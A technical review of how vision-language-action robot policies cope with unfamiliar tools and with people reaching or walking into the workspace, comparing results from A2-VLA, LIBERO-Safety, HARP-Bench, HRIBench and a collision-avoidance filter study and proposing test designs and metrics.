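VLA models seem to cope badly with unfamiliar tools, although there is little direct evidence. In *A2-VLA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot with 5 to 12 tools per task. The model succeeded in 22.0% of episodes with those tools and in 4.7% with new ones. A second version, which also received a numerical description of each tool's working part, succeeded in 46.0% of episodes with familiar tools and 35.3% with new ones. This is a single study of three tasks, and the new tools differed from the old ones in more than shape. Most other results on "unseen objects" come from tests in which the robot doesn't use the object as a tool.

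### Grasping, avoiding and using an unfamiliar object

A robot can pick up an unfamiliar spatula, steer around it, or scrape a pan with it. The robot's fingers touch the spatula when picking it up, and nothing should touch it when the robot steers around it. In scraping, the blade touches the pan some distance from the hand. Scraping is therefore the only one of these tasks in which a new spatula shape changes where the hand must go to make the same contact on the same spot of the pan.

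LIBERO-Safety, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, tests grasping and avoidance separately. The hardest level of its grasping suite puts objects in orientations missing from the training data, while the hardest level of its tabletop avoidance suite uses obstacles with new shapes. The table gives success rates (%) for four of the eight models.

| Model | Grasping, usual orientation | Grasping, new orientation | Avoiding familiar obstacles | Avoiding new obstacle shapes |
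|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7 | 19.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| VLA-JEPA | 60.7 | 16.7 | 52.7 | 49.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 40.0 |

New obstacle shapes made little difference to three of these models, perhaps because a path that clears a box often clears a vase too. New orientations lowered the success rates of all eight, probably because the robot has to turn its wrist in ways that no demonstration showed. Each level has its own five tasks, so comparisons between levels are rough. The planner result described earlier comes from a different suite and doesn't show how many of these grasps were possible.

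The grasping results suggest that policies struggle when the hand needs a pose they haven't practised. But the suite doesn't test tool shape. Laying a mug on its side changes only its orientation, and the robot doesn't have to do anything with the object's far end.

Choosing the right tool is a separate skill from gripping it in the right place. *ToolDex* (2026) asked vision-language models to list every tool that could plausibly do a job, and counted an answer as correct if any tool on the list matched the one a person had used. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 80%.

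### Where the hand has to go

The position of a tool's tip follows from the pose of the hand and the tool tip offset:

$$p_{\text{tip}} = p_{\text{hand}} + R\,d$$

Here $p_{\text{hand}}$ is the position of the hand, $R$ is its rotation, and $d$ is the tip offset, measured along the hand's own axes. Suppose the tool in the demonstrations has an offset of (0, 0, 15) cm, so its tip is 15 cm straight out from the gripper. The new tool has an offset of (3, 0, 20) cm, so its tip is 5 cm further out and 3 cm to one side. If the policy repeats its learned hand pose, the tip misses by

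$$\lVert R\,(d' - d)\rVert = \sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.8 \text{ cm}$$

The rotation $R$ affects the direction of the miss but not its size. To touch the target at the same angle, the hand has to stop 5 cm further back and 3 cm further to the other side.

Demonstrations with a single tool can't teach a policy to adjust for a tool's shape. If the tip is always 15 cm from the hand, then "stop the hand 15 cm short of the target" and "put the tip on the target" produce identical actions in every recording, so a network can learn either rule and get the same training loss. With several tools, the two rules produce different actions, but the network might still learn a separate distance for each tool instead of a general rule.

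As with a moved camera, a policy could largely avoid the problem by closing the gap between the tool's tip and the target in the image.

Even a policy that accounts for the offset perfectly will probably be less accurate with a longer tool, because the same error in the hand's angle moves the tip farther. If the hand is 5° off, the tip of a 15 cm tool moves by 1.3 cm and the tip of a 20 cm tool by 1.7 cm.

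The grip also matters, because holding a handle 2 cm further along changes the offset by 2 cm. Mosbach and Behnke (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Tool Use with Non-rigid Grasp-pose Registration*, measured how well one demonstrated grasp fits other tools of the same category. Reusing the grasp unchanged put a simulated hand's contact points 2.0 cm from their correct positions on mugs, 2.9 cm on drills and 3.9 cm on hammers. Adapting the grasp to each tool's shape reduced the error to less than 1 cm. If a robot picks up an unfamiliar hammer and misses the nail, its grasp may therefore be the cause.

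### A real robot with 25 unfamiliar tools

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on three tasks: hooking a keyring off one peg and hanging it on another, cutting through sand and putting the cut portion in a bowl, and lifting a plate from a rack onto a higher level. The tests measure tool use rather than grasping, because none of the success criteria includes picking up the tool and the system has access to each tool's position relative to the wrist.

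| Task | Tools in the demonstrations | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Move keyring | 10 | 10 |
| Cut sand | 12 | 10 |
| Lift plate | 5 | 5 |

Each tool in the demonstrations has 10 recordings. For the unseen tools, the system gets only colour and depth images.

The A²-VLA method combines π0.5 with an agent, here GPT-6 Astra running in a loop with a simulator. Before the real robot moves, the agent rebuilds the demonstrations in simulation, compares how the different tools do the job, identifies the functional region (the part of the tool that performs the task), and writes a procedure for finding the corresponding region on other tools.

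To test a region on a new tool, the agent takes a robot motion that worked with an old tool and recalculates it, so that the new tool's region follows the same path:

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q'} \sum_{t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\big(f^{\text{new}}(q'_t),\, f^{\text{old}}_t\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(Q')$$

$Q'$ is a candidate sequence of joint positions $q'_t$, and $f$ gives the position and orientation (pose) of the functional region. The first term penalises differences between the two regions' poses, and the second penalises jerky motion. The optimisation reverses the tip calculation by starting from the desired pose of the functional region and solving for the joint positions.

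If the simulated robot fails, the agent revises the region and tries again. With one tool in the keyring task, the first region missed the ring, the second didn't enter it, and the third entered it but tilted forward, so the ring slid off as the tool rose. The agent settled on a flat or slightly hollow stretch near the tip, which the robot has to keep almost level because the correct tip position alone would not have been enough.

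The policy receives the region as 12 numbers:

- Three numbers give its position.
- Six give the line along it, such as the line of a cutting edge. For lifting plates, they give the axis perpendicular to the supporting surface.
- Three give a direction, such as the side on which a hook opens. They are zero for a plain rod that has no such side.

A cutting edge has no front or back, so the vectors $t$ and $-t$ describe the same edge. The agent therefore encodes the matrix $t\,t^{\top}$, which is the same for both vectors. This matrix has six distinct entries, whereas a line that points one way needs only three numbers.

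The system recalculates these numbers from the arm's joint angles as the arm moves, so the network doesn't have to infer where the tool's working region is. A small encoder turns them into one extra input vector, which the network receives along with the images, the instruction and the robot's state. The network is also trained to predict where the region will be after each command in the action chunk. To teach the policy to follow the description, one tenth of the training data consists of altered demonstrations, in which the region starts out of place and a replanned motion brings it back.

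### What the functional regions changed

The table gives average success rates (%) across the three tasks. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, except the one for direct control by GPT-6 Astra, which comes from 60.

| Version | Tools in the demonstrations | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 22.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra moving the arm directly | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| π0.5 with regions, no refinement in simulation | 35.3 | 22.0 |
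| π0.5 with refined regions (A²-VLA) | 46.0 | 35.3 |
| π0.5 with regions provided by a person | 54.0 | 47.3 |

With unseen tools, π0.5 on its own succeeded in 5 of 50 episodes on the keyring task, 2 of 50 on the plate task and none of 50 on the sand task. Training with at least five tools per task was therefore not enough to teach it a general rule.

The last row is the best evidence that geometry was the problem. That policy saw the same unfamiliar tools in its camera images, yet its success fell by only 6.7 points, so unfamiliar colours and outlines alone evidently don't have to ruin the policy. But the tools' appearance may have confused π0.5, and the description may have helped the network ignore it. The study didn't include a recoloured tool, which would have tested this.

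Zhou, Huang and colleagues emphasise that A²-VLA outperformed π0.5 by 30.7 percentage points on unseen tools. Much of that gain isn't specific to unseen tools, because A²-VLA also led by 24 points on the tools in the demonstrations. When the tools changed, success fell by 10.7 points for A²-VLA and 17.3 points for π0.5. These drops understate the difference between the models, because π0.5 started at only 22.0% and couldn't fall much further. It kept about a fifth of its success, while A²-VLA kept about three quarters. If A²-VLA trained on the replanned motions and π0.5 didn't, that may also explain part of the gain.

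GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well with both sets of tools when it moved the arm directly, presumably because it had not trained on either. It beat the fine-tuned π0.5 by 20 points with unseen tools. A policy fine-tuned on a few tools can evidently do worse with new ones than a general model that has never trained on the task.

The paper's highest figure, 86.1%, is the success rate in simulation when the robot executes the recalculated motions for unseen tools, so it doesn't measure the VLA model. The agent had refined the regions by running much the same test, which makes a high score unsurprising. Without refinement, the three tasks averaged 62%. The real robot's 35.3% is the relevant figure for a VLA model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy sometimes fails to follow a correct description.

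Success also varied between unfamiliar tools in the simulated tests. When the agent learned the keyring task from a single tool, the average success rate across unseen tools was 56.2%, but rates for individual tools ranged from 0% to 100%, so a test with only one new tool could have given almost any result. When the agent learned from five tools, the average was 81.3% and the range was only 78.7% to 86.4%.

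### What should stay the same between tools?

Researchers studied how robots could use unfamiliar tools before VLA models were common. *Learning Generalizable Tool-use Skills through Trajectory Generation* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolGen, trained on four dough-shaping tasks with one tool and 200 simulated recordings per task. ToolGen represents the tool as a cloud of points. A network generates this cloud in a suitable starting pose and predicts how it should move to shape the dough. An optimiser then positions the real tool to match the generated cloud at each step.

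Each method's score is based on how much it reduced the difference between the dough's shape and the goal shape, where 1 is a perfect result. ToolGen scored 0.91 with the training tools and 0.72 with three unseen tools per task. The best competing method scored 0.43 with the unseen tools.

Another comparison, more useful to testers, involved a version that kept ToolGen's way of choosing the starting pose but used a more conventional network to predict the later movements directly. This version scored 0.94 with the training tools, slightly above ToolGen, and 0.30 with the unseen ones, so a test with familiar tools alone would have favoured the worse method.

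ToolGen also worked on a real robot, where it scored 0.77 with unfamiliar tools, compared with 0.83 for two human volunteers. But it needed about 23 seconds to plan each motion, and it sometimes generated a poor point cloud for a new tool. It takes point clouds of the scene and the desired dough shape instead of images and an instruction, so it isn't a VLA model.

More recent methods differ in what they transfer from one situation to another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixel to Poses*, predict the path of the tool's centre using videos of people at work. This makes sense when a robot hand replaces a human hand, because the tool still has to move in the same way, but less sense when the tool changes. If a spatula is 5 cm longer and its centre follows the old path, the blade overshoots by about 2.5 cm, assuming the spatula's weight is spread evenly. Their 17 tool categories include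 many spatulas and hammers, so the network may have learned to compensate, but that would need a separate test.

*FuncBridge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how seven points will move in the image: the point on the tool that should make contact, the target, and five others on the tool. A second network turns these paths into robot motions. The paper also introduces a simulated benchmark in which the robot hits, sweeps or hooks an object. The policies learn from robot demonstrations with a hammer, a pickaxe, a T-shaped object and a mustard bottle, and are then tested with a scoop, a shoe and a book.

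Zhou, Wang and colleagues report that FuncBridge did better with the unseen tools than three other methods, none of which is a VLA model. All the methods receive the initial positions of the contact point and the target, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a policy can find the working part of a shoe. "Unseen" means only that the tools were absent from the robot demonstrations. The network that predicts the points learns from recordings without robot actions, which can cover a wider range of tools.

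Some researchers call this problem functional generalisation and distinguish it from generalising to new objects of the same category, where they argue the underlying motion stays the same. That isn't quite right for tools, because a longer hammer is still a hammer but the hand has to stop in a different place. Conversely, if a robot holds a wooden spoon so that its end is where the hammer's head was relative to the hand, the old hand position still works. Testers should therefore record the offset from the hand to the tool's tip as well as the tool's category.

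### Sweeping with a banana

In *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot watched a video of a person sweeping a plastic block into a dustpan with a brush, then swept a wooden block into a cardboard box with a banana. The robot had not been trained on the sweeping task, and its training videos had always matched the robot's scene.

Xiang and colleagues present this as an example and don't give a success rate. The related score of 84 out of 100 is an average grade for how well the robot completed the task in ten trials of sweeping with a cup. Those trials tested a new task rather than a tool that differed from the one in the video. Unlike a standard VLA model, the model follows a human video and receives no written instruction.

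The banana is also weak evidence about geometry because a block several centimetres wide still moves if the tool strikes it off centre. A policy could therefore repeat the motion from the video with a tip error of a few centimetres and succeed. Xiang and colleagues also showed the robot a video of someone passing a pen from one hand to the other, but left its table empty. The robot performed the handover motion anyway. This shows that it follows the video closely, which is useful for learning new procedures, but copying the motion too closely with a longer tool causes it to miss.

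### A scenario group for tools

In the LIBERO tasks described above, the gripper handles objects directly. The tester therefore has to add a task that needs a tool and record demonstrations of it. A good choice is pressing a button with the end of a rod. The button is 2 cm wide and sits on a raised box, so a small miss counts as a failure.

The robot should hold the rod level and lower it onto the button. The end of a longer rod then comes down 5 cm past the button, and the miss is easy to measure. If the rod pointed straight down, a longer one would reach the button sooner and might still press it.

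The last column of the table shows how far the tip would miss if the policy repeated its learned hand pose.

| Tool | Tip offset (cm) | Predicted miss (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Training rod | (0, 0, 15) | 0 |
| Recoloured rod | (0, 0, 15) | 0 |
| Wooden spoon with the same offset | (0, 0, 15) | 0 |
| Slightly longer rod | (0, 0, 17) | 2.0 |
| Longer rod | (0, 0, 20) | 5.0 |
| Rod with its end bent to one side | (3, 0, 15) | 3.0 |
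| Longer rod with a bent end | (3, 0, 20) | 5.8 |
| Different tools with the same function | (3, 0, 20) | 5.8 |

The recoloured rod and the spoon are the controls for appearance, since both need the old hand motion. The last row should include at least five tools, such as a ladle or a hooked stick, with separate results for each, because success rates varied widely from tool to tool in the A²-VLA simulations.

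A test of tool shape has to keep mass and grip constant. Enlarging the whole rod by a third would make it about 2.4 times as heavy and thicken the part the gripper holds. The tester should instead stretch only the part beyond the fingers and give every tool the training rod's mass and centre of mass, which simulators such as MuJoCo allow. Each episode, including the demonstrations, should start with the tool already fixed in the gripper.

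Each tool also needs its own feasibility check, in which the planner gets the true tip offset and has to press the button from every starting position in the group. With the longer rod, the hand has to stay 5 cm further back, in a position that the arm may not be able to reach or that other furniture may block. For the three tools with an offset of 15 cm, replaying a successful demonstration is usually enough. The tester should confirm that the tip is visible in at least one camera view.

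Comparing three versions of the policy would help explain the failures:

- One learns only from the 15 cm rod.
- One learns from rods between 12 and 18 cm long, so a 20 cm rod is still outside its training range. If it does much better than the first, varied tools have taught it to use the tip.
- One learns only from the 15 cm rod but also receives the tip's current position, which the simulator knows exactly. Its demonstrations should include some replanned motions, as in A²-VLA, or it may learn to ignore the extra input. If it succeeds where the others fail, they probably couldn't work out the tip's position from the images.

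Success rates alone would hide partial progress. A policy that corrects for 60% of a 5 cm change still misses the button by 2 cm, so it fails as often as one that corrects for nothing. The tester should therefore record the horizontal error $e$ between the tip and the button's centre at first contact, and compare it with the predicted miss $m = R\,(d' - d)$:

$$k = \frac{e \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}$$

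The value of $k$ is 1 if the policy repeats its old hand pose and about 0 if it corrects fully for the new tool. For example, if the longer, bent rod lands 2.7 cm to the side and 4.6 cm past the button, $k$ is 0.91, which means the policy has barely adapted. For tools with no predicted miss, the plain distance from the button is enough.

Only contact by the tool's end should count as success, because otherwise a policy could press the button with the middle of the rod. Zhou, Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule in their simulated benchmark, where a hit counts only if the designated point strikes the target. For a tool with a blade or a hook, the tester should also record the angle of the working part.

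The choice of measuring point also needs care. When Mosbach and Behnke rewarded a simulated robot for lifting a drill, they first measured height at the origin of the drill's coordinates, which was at its tip. The robot learned to tilt the tip upwards without lifting the drill off the table. They solved this by measuring the height of the lowest point on the drill's surface.

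## What do policies do when a person reaches or walks into the workspace?

VLA models trained only on scenes without obstacles usually carry on as if nothing were in the way. The best-controlled evidence for this comes from tests with objects, not people. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) found that π0.5 disturbed a nearby object in 65.62% of episodes. Models trained around simulated people also do badly. In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, and the best completed 19% of its episodes and hit the person in 21%. None of the studies described below keeps a direction of approach out of training, so they can't show how a policy responds to a person arriving from an unfamiliar side.

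Suppose the robot is carrying the soup can to the basket when someone reaches across the table. It can fail in several ways:

- No reaction: the arm follows the path it would have taken with nobody there.
- Late reaction: the arm stops or turns, but too late to avoid contact.
- Freezing: the arm stops or hovers at a safe distance and never finishes the task.
- Distraction: the person stays clear of the arm's path, but their appearance in the images makes the policy miss the can or the basket.

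A success rate combines all of these behaviors. A collision rate counts contact separately, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that never reacted from one that reacted too late.

### An animated person at the table

HARP-Bench has 37 simulated tasks in which an avatar, an animated human figure, acts while the policy controls the robot. The tasks fall into four groups:

- In 7 cueing tasks, the person's activity shows what the robot should do, such as take a knife that the person holds out.
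- In 10 contribution tasks, the person does part of the job, such as putting one of two shoes in a box.
- In 10 interruption tasks, the person picks up an object that the robot is about to grasp, and the robot has to wait for it to come back.
- In 10 co-presence tasks, the person does unrelated work nearby.

The last three groups use the same ten jobs, so the benchmark covers far fewer than 37 skills. The avatars follow scripts and don't adapt to the robot, although the position of the robot's gripper can trigger an interruption. Any collision with the person makes the episode a failure.

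Zhou, Zong and colleagues trained two VLA models, π0 and the smaller SmolVLA, and two imitation-learning models, ACT and Diffusion Policy. They used 300 scripted demonstrations of each task for training and 100 new random seeds per task for testing. The tests therefore included the same kinds of human activity as the training data. The avatars can walk up to the table, but the researchers don't break down the results by direction of approach.

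For comparison, two scripted experts did the same tasks. Both receive the exact positions of the objects and plan their own paths, but only one also receives the person's position and current action. The table gives success rates (%).

| Policy | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows about the person | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
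| Expert that doesn't | 38 | 54 | 0 | 97 | 48 |
| π0 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 31 | 19 |
| ACT | 11 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 17 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| SmolVLA | 11 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first expert's 99% shows that nearly all the scenes have a solution. The second expert succeeded in 97% of co-presence episodes without knowing that anyone was there, so the person is rarely in the way of a sensible path. The co-presence tasks therefore test distraction much more than avoidance.

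### Is the person the cause of the failures?

π0's 19% doesn't answer this question, because Zhou, Zong and colleagues don't report how often π0 succeeds at the same jobs with nobody present. It may simply be bad at many of them. In the co-presence version of a task that involves arranging blocks by size, it succeeded in only 5% of episodes, which leaves almost no room for an interruption to do further damage.

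Stacking three bowls is a better test because both models could usually do it when the person did unrelated work. π0 succeeded 93% of the time and ACT 77%. When the person picked up a bowl partway through, success fell to 32% for π0 and 2% for ACT. When the person stacked one of the bowls, it fell to 2% for π0 and 1% for ACT. Most of these failures must therefore come from what the person did to the task.

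The example the paper highlights is much weaker. On a bin-filling task, π0 succeeded in 21% of co-presence episodes and 16% of interruption episodes. With 100 episodes of each, a five-point gap could easily be chance.

Only ACT has a control without a person. In a separate experiment on 25 of the tasks, Zhou, Zong and colleagues trained one ACT policy per task, either on demonstrations without people or on matching demonstrations with people. The table gives average success rates (%).

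| Training demonstrations | Nobody present | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 42 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| With people | 41 | 18 | 8 | 19 |

Without such training, ACT's success rate fell by two thirds when a person merely worked nearby. This is the best evidence of distraction in any of these studies, but it isn't conclusive, because ACT's path may bring it closer to the person than the expert's path does, and the avatar may hide objects from the camera. Training with people should have made their appearance familiar, yet success in the co-presence tasks rose only to 19%, less than half the rate with nobody present, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A test with a person who stands still and out of reach would help separate the effects of appearance and movement.

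A small test on a real arm showed the same pattern. ACT policies trained in the simulator without people put the objects in a bin in 12 of 30 trials when the robot worked alone, 4 of 30 when a person helped, and none of 30 when a person interrupted. Training on matching simulated demonstrations raised successes to 10 of 30 when a person helped, but the policies still failed every trial when a person interrupted.

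### Collisions and distance in HARP-Bench

Zhou, Zong and colleagues report three safety measures over all 37 tasks: the collision rate; the robot's closest distance to the person, averaged over episodes; and the share of time the robot spends within 10 cm of the person.

| Policy | Collision rate (%) | Average closest distance (cm) | Time within 10 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows about the person | 0 | 15.8 | 5.7 |
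| Expert that doesn't | 29.9 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| ACT | 10.2 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.4 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| π0 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| SmolVLA | 21.4 | 10.4 | 9.3 |

The expert that ignores the person collided more often than any of the learned models. Since it rarely failed in the co-presence tasks, its collision rate in the other 27 tasks must average about 40%. It is capable enough to reach the object that the person is also reaching for. A less capable policy may never get that far, so a low collision rate can result from incompetence as well as caution.

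ACT has the best safety scores among the learned models, but it completes only a tenth of its episodes. The scores can't show whether it kept away from the person or just failed elsewhere on the table. Zhou, Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't directly measure whether a robot waits or changes its route when it should.

Being within 10 cm of a person isn't always a fault. Even the expert that never collides spends 5.7% of its time that close, probably because tasks such as handing over an object require it. The 10 cm limit is the benchmark's own convention and doesn't come from a safety standard.

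The paper attributes 60% to 66% of the learned models' failures to manipulation or recovery, meaning the robot failed to handle an object or to resume after the person changed something. Collisions account for another 22% to 27%, and most of the rest are errors such as choosing the wrong object. These ranges can't cover all four models, because ACT failed in about 90% of episodes and collided in 10.2%, so collisions make up only about 11% of its failures. The manipulation or recovery category is also too broad for diagnosing failures, because it would include both a robot that froze and one that dropped a shoe.

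### Why high scores in LIBERO-Safety say little about approach

LIBERO-Safety has two suites that involve people. In the interaction suite, the robot works alongside a simulated stand-in for a person. In the hand-avoidance suite, it has to get around a hand holding an object. The table gives success rates (%) from Cui and colleagues, who count any safety violation as a failure.

| Suite and level | What the level contains | In the training data? | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
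|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction 0 | Usual positions | Yes | 84.7 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Interaction 1 | Person and objects shifted | Yes | 88.7 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Interaction 2 | Reworded instructions | No | 83.3 | 68.7 | 20.7 |
| Hand avoidance 0 | Stationary hand | Yes | 55.3 | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Hand avoidance 1 | Moving hand | Yes | 58.7 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| Hand avoidance 2 | New hand poses and held objects | No | 51.3 | 42.7 | 0.7 |

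π0.5's 88.7% with a shifted person looks like evidence that it can cope with people in unexpected places. But the fine-tuning data included that level, so the shifts were not out of distribution. The hardest interaction level changes only the wording of the instruction, and its 83.3% is a result about language.

The hardest avoidance level withholds the pose of the hand and the object in it from training, but not the direction from which a hand arrives. The moving hands belong to the level that the policies trained on, and they follow a preset line or circle regardless of what the robot does.

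π0's scores in the avoidance suite are too low to show any effect of movement, since it failed almost every time even with a stationary hand. Its gap to π0.5 may also be partly due to training. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned both models for 30,000 steps, but each step used 256 examples for π0.5 and 32 for π0.

At the hardest avoidance level, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes and failed in 48.7%, while OpenVLA-OFT collided in 11.7% and failed in 57.3%. About four fifths of each model's failures happened without a collision. In the failed episodes they looked at, Cui and colleagues often saw the arm halt or swing back and forth until time ran out, or bend into a position it couldn't continue from. In other episodes, the robot picked up the wrong object. Cui and colleagues don't count these failures separately or repeat the episodes without the hand, so some of the failures may be unrelated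 to it.

Policies seem to learn this restraint from the demonstrations. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles, the collision rate in safety-critical scenes was 60.3% for π0.5 and 64.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. They don't specify which suites these figures cover, so the comparison with the 10.0% above is rough. Still, if avoidance depends this heavily on the demonstrations, policies may not avoid a person who approaches in a way the demonstrations don't include.

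### A person who gets in the way

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the simulated person one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, a collaborator works with it, and an intruder disrupts its task. The researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, π0.5 and ACT on 50 recordings per task and tested them on 10 others. The table gives success rates (%).

| Model | Instructor | Collaborator | Intruder |
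|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 10.0 |
| ACT | 43.3 | 37.1 | 10.0 |

The reported rates fit a split of three instructor tasks, seven collaborator tasks and three intruder tasks. If that is right, each model succeeded in 3 of 30 intruder episodes, and the identical scores don't show that the models are equally good. The intruder tasks also have no version without the intruder, so the 10% reflects both the intrusion and the difficulty of the tasks.

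Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that after an intrusion, the policies often continued with their original plan and came too close to the person or failed to restore the scene. With a collaborator, they often acted too early or too late. The researchers also report response latencies between 0.000 and 0.016 in the intruder tasks. Taken at face value, these would mean that the policies responded almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with how often they continued with their original plan.

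HRIBench labels the direction of approach when it generates human motions. Its test recordings differ from the training recordings in timing, movement and starting scene, but it doesn't reserve any direction for testing or separate the scores by direction. Someone with access to the labels could presumably split the data by direction without building new scenes.

ForesightSafety-VLA includes "collaborative" safety among its physical hazards, but the term refers to the distance between a robot's two arms. No person enters those scenes, and Lyu and colleagues list human-robot interaction as future work.

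### Moving objects instead of people

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the public version of π0.5 for LIBERO with an object placed near its target or in its path. The object stayed still or moved at 5 cm per second in one of five ways, with 624 episodes for each condition. They then repeated the episodes with a filter that adjusts the policy's commands to keep the arm away from the object. The table gives collision rates (%).

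| Movement of the object | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 21.2 |
| Circle with a 2.5 cm radius | 78.9 | 33.7 |
| 5 cm, then stops | 72.8 | 25.3 |
| Back and forth over 30 cm | 59.6 | 36.5 |
| 15 cm, then stops | 53.0 | 24.5 |
| 30 cm, then stops | 46.0 | 22.4 |
| Average | 65.6 | 27.3 |

"Collision" here means that the object ended up more than 1 mm from where it should have been, which can happen without the robot touching it. If only episodes with recorded contact between the robot and the object count as collisions, the average collision rates are 53.85% without the filter and 13.17% with it.

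π0.5 did worst with the stationary object, and collided less often the further the object moved before stopping, probably because the object was leaving the arm's path. If slow reactions were the main problem, moving objects should have been harder to avoid. This suggests that the policy doesn't avoid the object at all. The standard LIBERO demonstrations it was trained on aren't about avoiding hazards, so it had little chance to learn to.

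The filter knows nothing about the task. It solves a small optimisation problem before each command, which in simplified form is

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_k(u) \ge -\alpha\, h_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the motion the policy outputs, and $u$ is the motion the robot will carry out. $h_k$ is the gap between the object and part $k$ of the arm, and $\dot h_k$ is its rate of change. Five simple shapes cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. With $\alpha = 10$, a part 2 cm from the object may approach it at no more than 20 cm per second, and the limit shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

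The filter left π0.5's overall success rate almost unchanged, at 61.4% compared with 62.9%, but this hides a large shift in how episodes ended. Lyu and colleagues sort episodes by whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule. The same split follows from Agarwal and Raghunathan's averages (%):

| Outcome | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29.4 | 50.4 |
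| Task completed, with a collision | 33.6 | 11.0 |
| Task failed, no collision | 5.0 | 22.3 |
| Task failed, with a collision | 32.0 | 16.3 |

Without the filter, more than half of π0.5's successes involved a collision, and ordinary LIBERO scoring would have counted them as successes. With the filter, failures without a collision became more than four times as common. Some of these failures may be a form of freezing, because the policy gets no information about the filter's corrections until its next observation and may keep commanding a motion that the filter blocks.

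These results may not carry over to people. The filter updates the object's position every quarter of a second and doesn't account for its speed in between. At 5 cm per second, the object moves 1.25 cm between updates, but a hand reaching at 1 m per second would move 25 cm. In tests on a real arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The person was there only to move the hazard, and the filter wasn't protecting their hand.

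### Which tests can tell the failures apart?

| Study | No reaction or late reaction | Freezing | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-Bench | Combined as collisions | Combined with other failures | Partly, from ACT's results with and without people |
| LIBERO-Safety | Combined as collisions | Described but not counted | No |
| HRIBench | Described, with an unclear measure of latency | No | No |
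| Agarwal and Raghunathan, objects only | Partly, by comparing still and moving objects | Partly, as failures without a collision | No |

To tell whether a policy reacted late or not at all, we need a matching episode without the person, started from the same saved state and with the same random noise in the policy. The policy didn't react if the arm follows the same path in both episodes until contact, and it reacted too late if the paths separate shortly before contact. None of these studies reports such pairs of episodes for people.

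Testers can identify freezing only if the episode continues after the person has moved away. HARP-Bench's interruption tasks already do this when the person puts the object back, but they are scored only on whether the robot finished without a collision. If testers also recorded when the arm stopped and whether it moved again, they could distinguish a robot that waited too long from one that resumed promptly and then dropped the object.

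## How can human approach paths be varied and scored?

Testers can vary the approaching person's direction, height, speed, moment of entry, visibility to the cameras and behaviour on arrival. They should score contact separately from task completion, because a robot can avoid most contact by stopping permanently, and may still complete its task while ignoring people.

### The parameters of an approach path

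- Direction is the angle from which the person arrives, seen from above. Here 0° is opposite the robot, 90° is its left and −90° is its right.
- Height determines what the person might touch. A hand just above the table meets the gripper, while an arm 30 cm higher may meet the robot's wrist or forearm.
- Speed determines how many pictures the policy gets before contact.
- The moment of entry should be relative to the grasp, not the clock. Five seconds into an episode, one policy may be carrying the can while another is still reaching for it.
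- Visibility covers which cameras see the person, and from when. It mostly follows from the other parameters, so the tester measures it instead of setting it.
- Behaviour is what the person does on arrival: cross the robot's path and leave, reach for the same object, or stop in the way.

The direction a person reaches from matters partly because the forearm is also an obstacle. Two people reaching from opposite sides of the table can hold a hand over the same spot, but their forearms will block opposite halves of the table. A policy that has learned to pass to the right of a hand may steer into an arm that comes from the right.

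### Where the simulated motion comes from

For *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) recorded people with a Vicon motion-capture system and replayed the recordings in simulation. Robots in the benchmark learn by trial and error on eight tasks, such as handovers and lifting a board with a person, with 8 to 15 recordings per task. The benchmark runs on robosuite and MuJoCo, as LIBERO does, which should make it easier to add its simulated people to LIBERO scenes.

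Zhou and colleagues animate the people in HARP-Bench with movement clips fitted to a range of human models. A script attaches an object to the avatar's hand at one frame of the animation and releases it at a later frame.

For LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues produced 462 pairs of hands and objects by combining MANO and GrabNet. MANO is a model of the human hand that turns a short list of numbers into a hand of a particular shape and pose. GrabNet is a neural network that generates plausible grasps for a given object. These tools determine how the fingers hold a cup, but not how the cup travels, so the moving hands follow preset lines and circles.

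| Source of motion | Strength for approach tests | Weakness for approach tests |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture (Human-Robot Gym) | Natural movement of the whole body | Few recordings, and hard to change one parameter alone |
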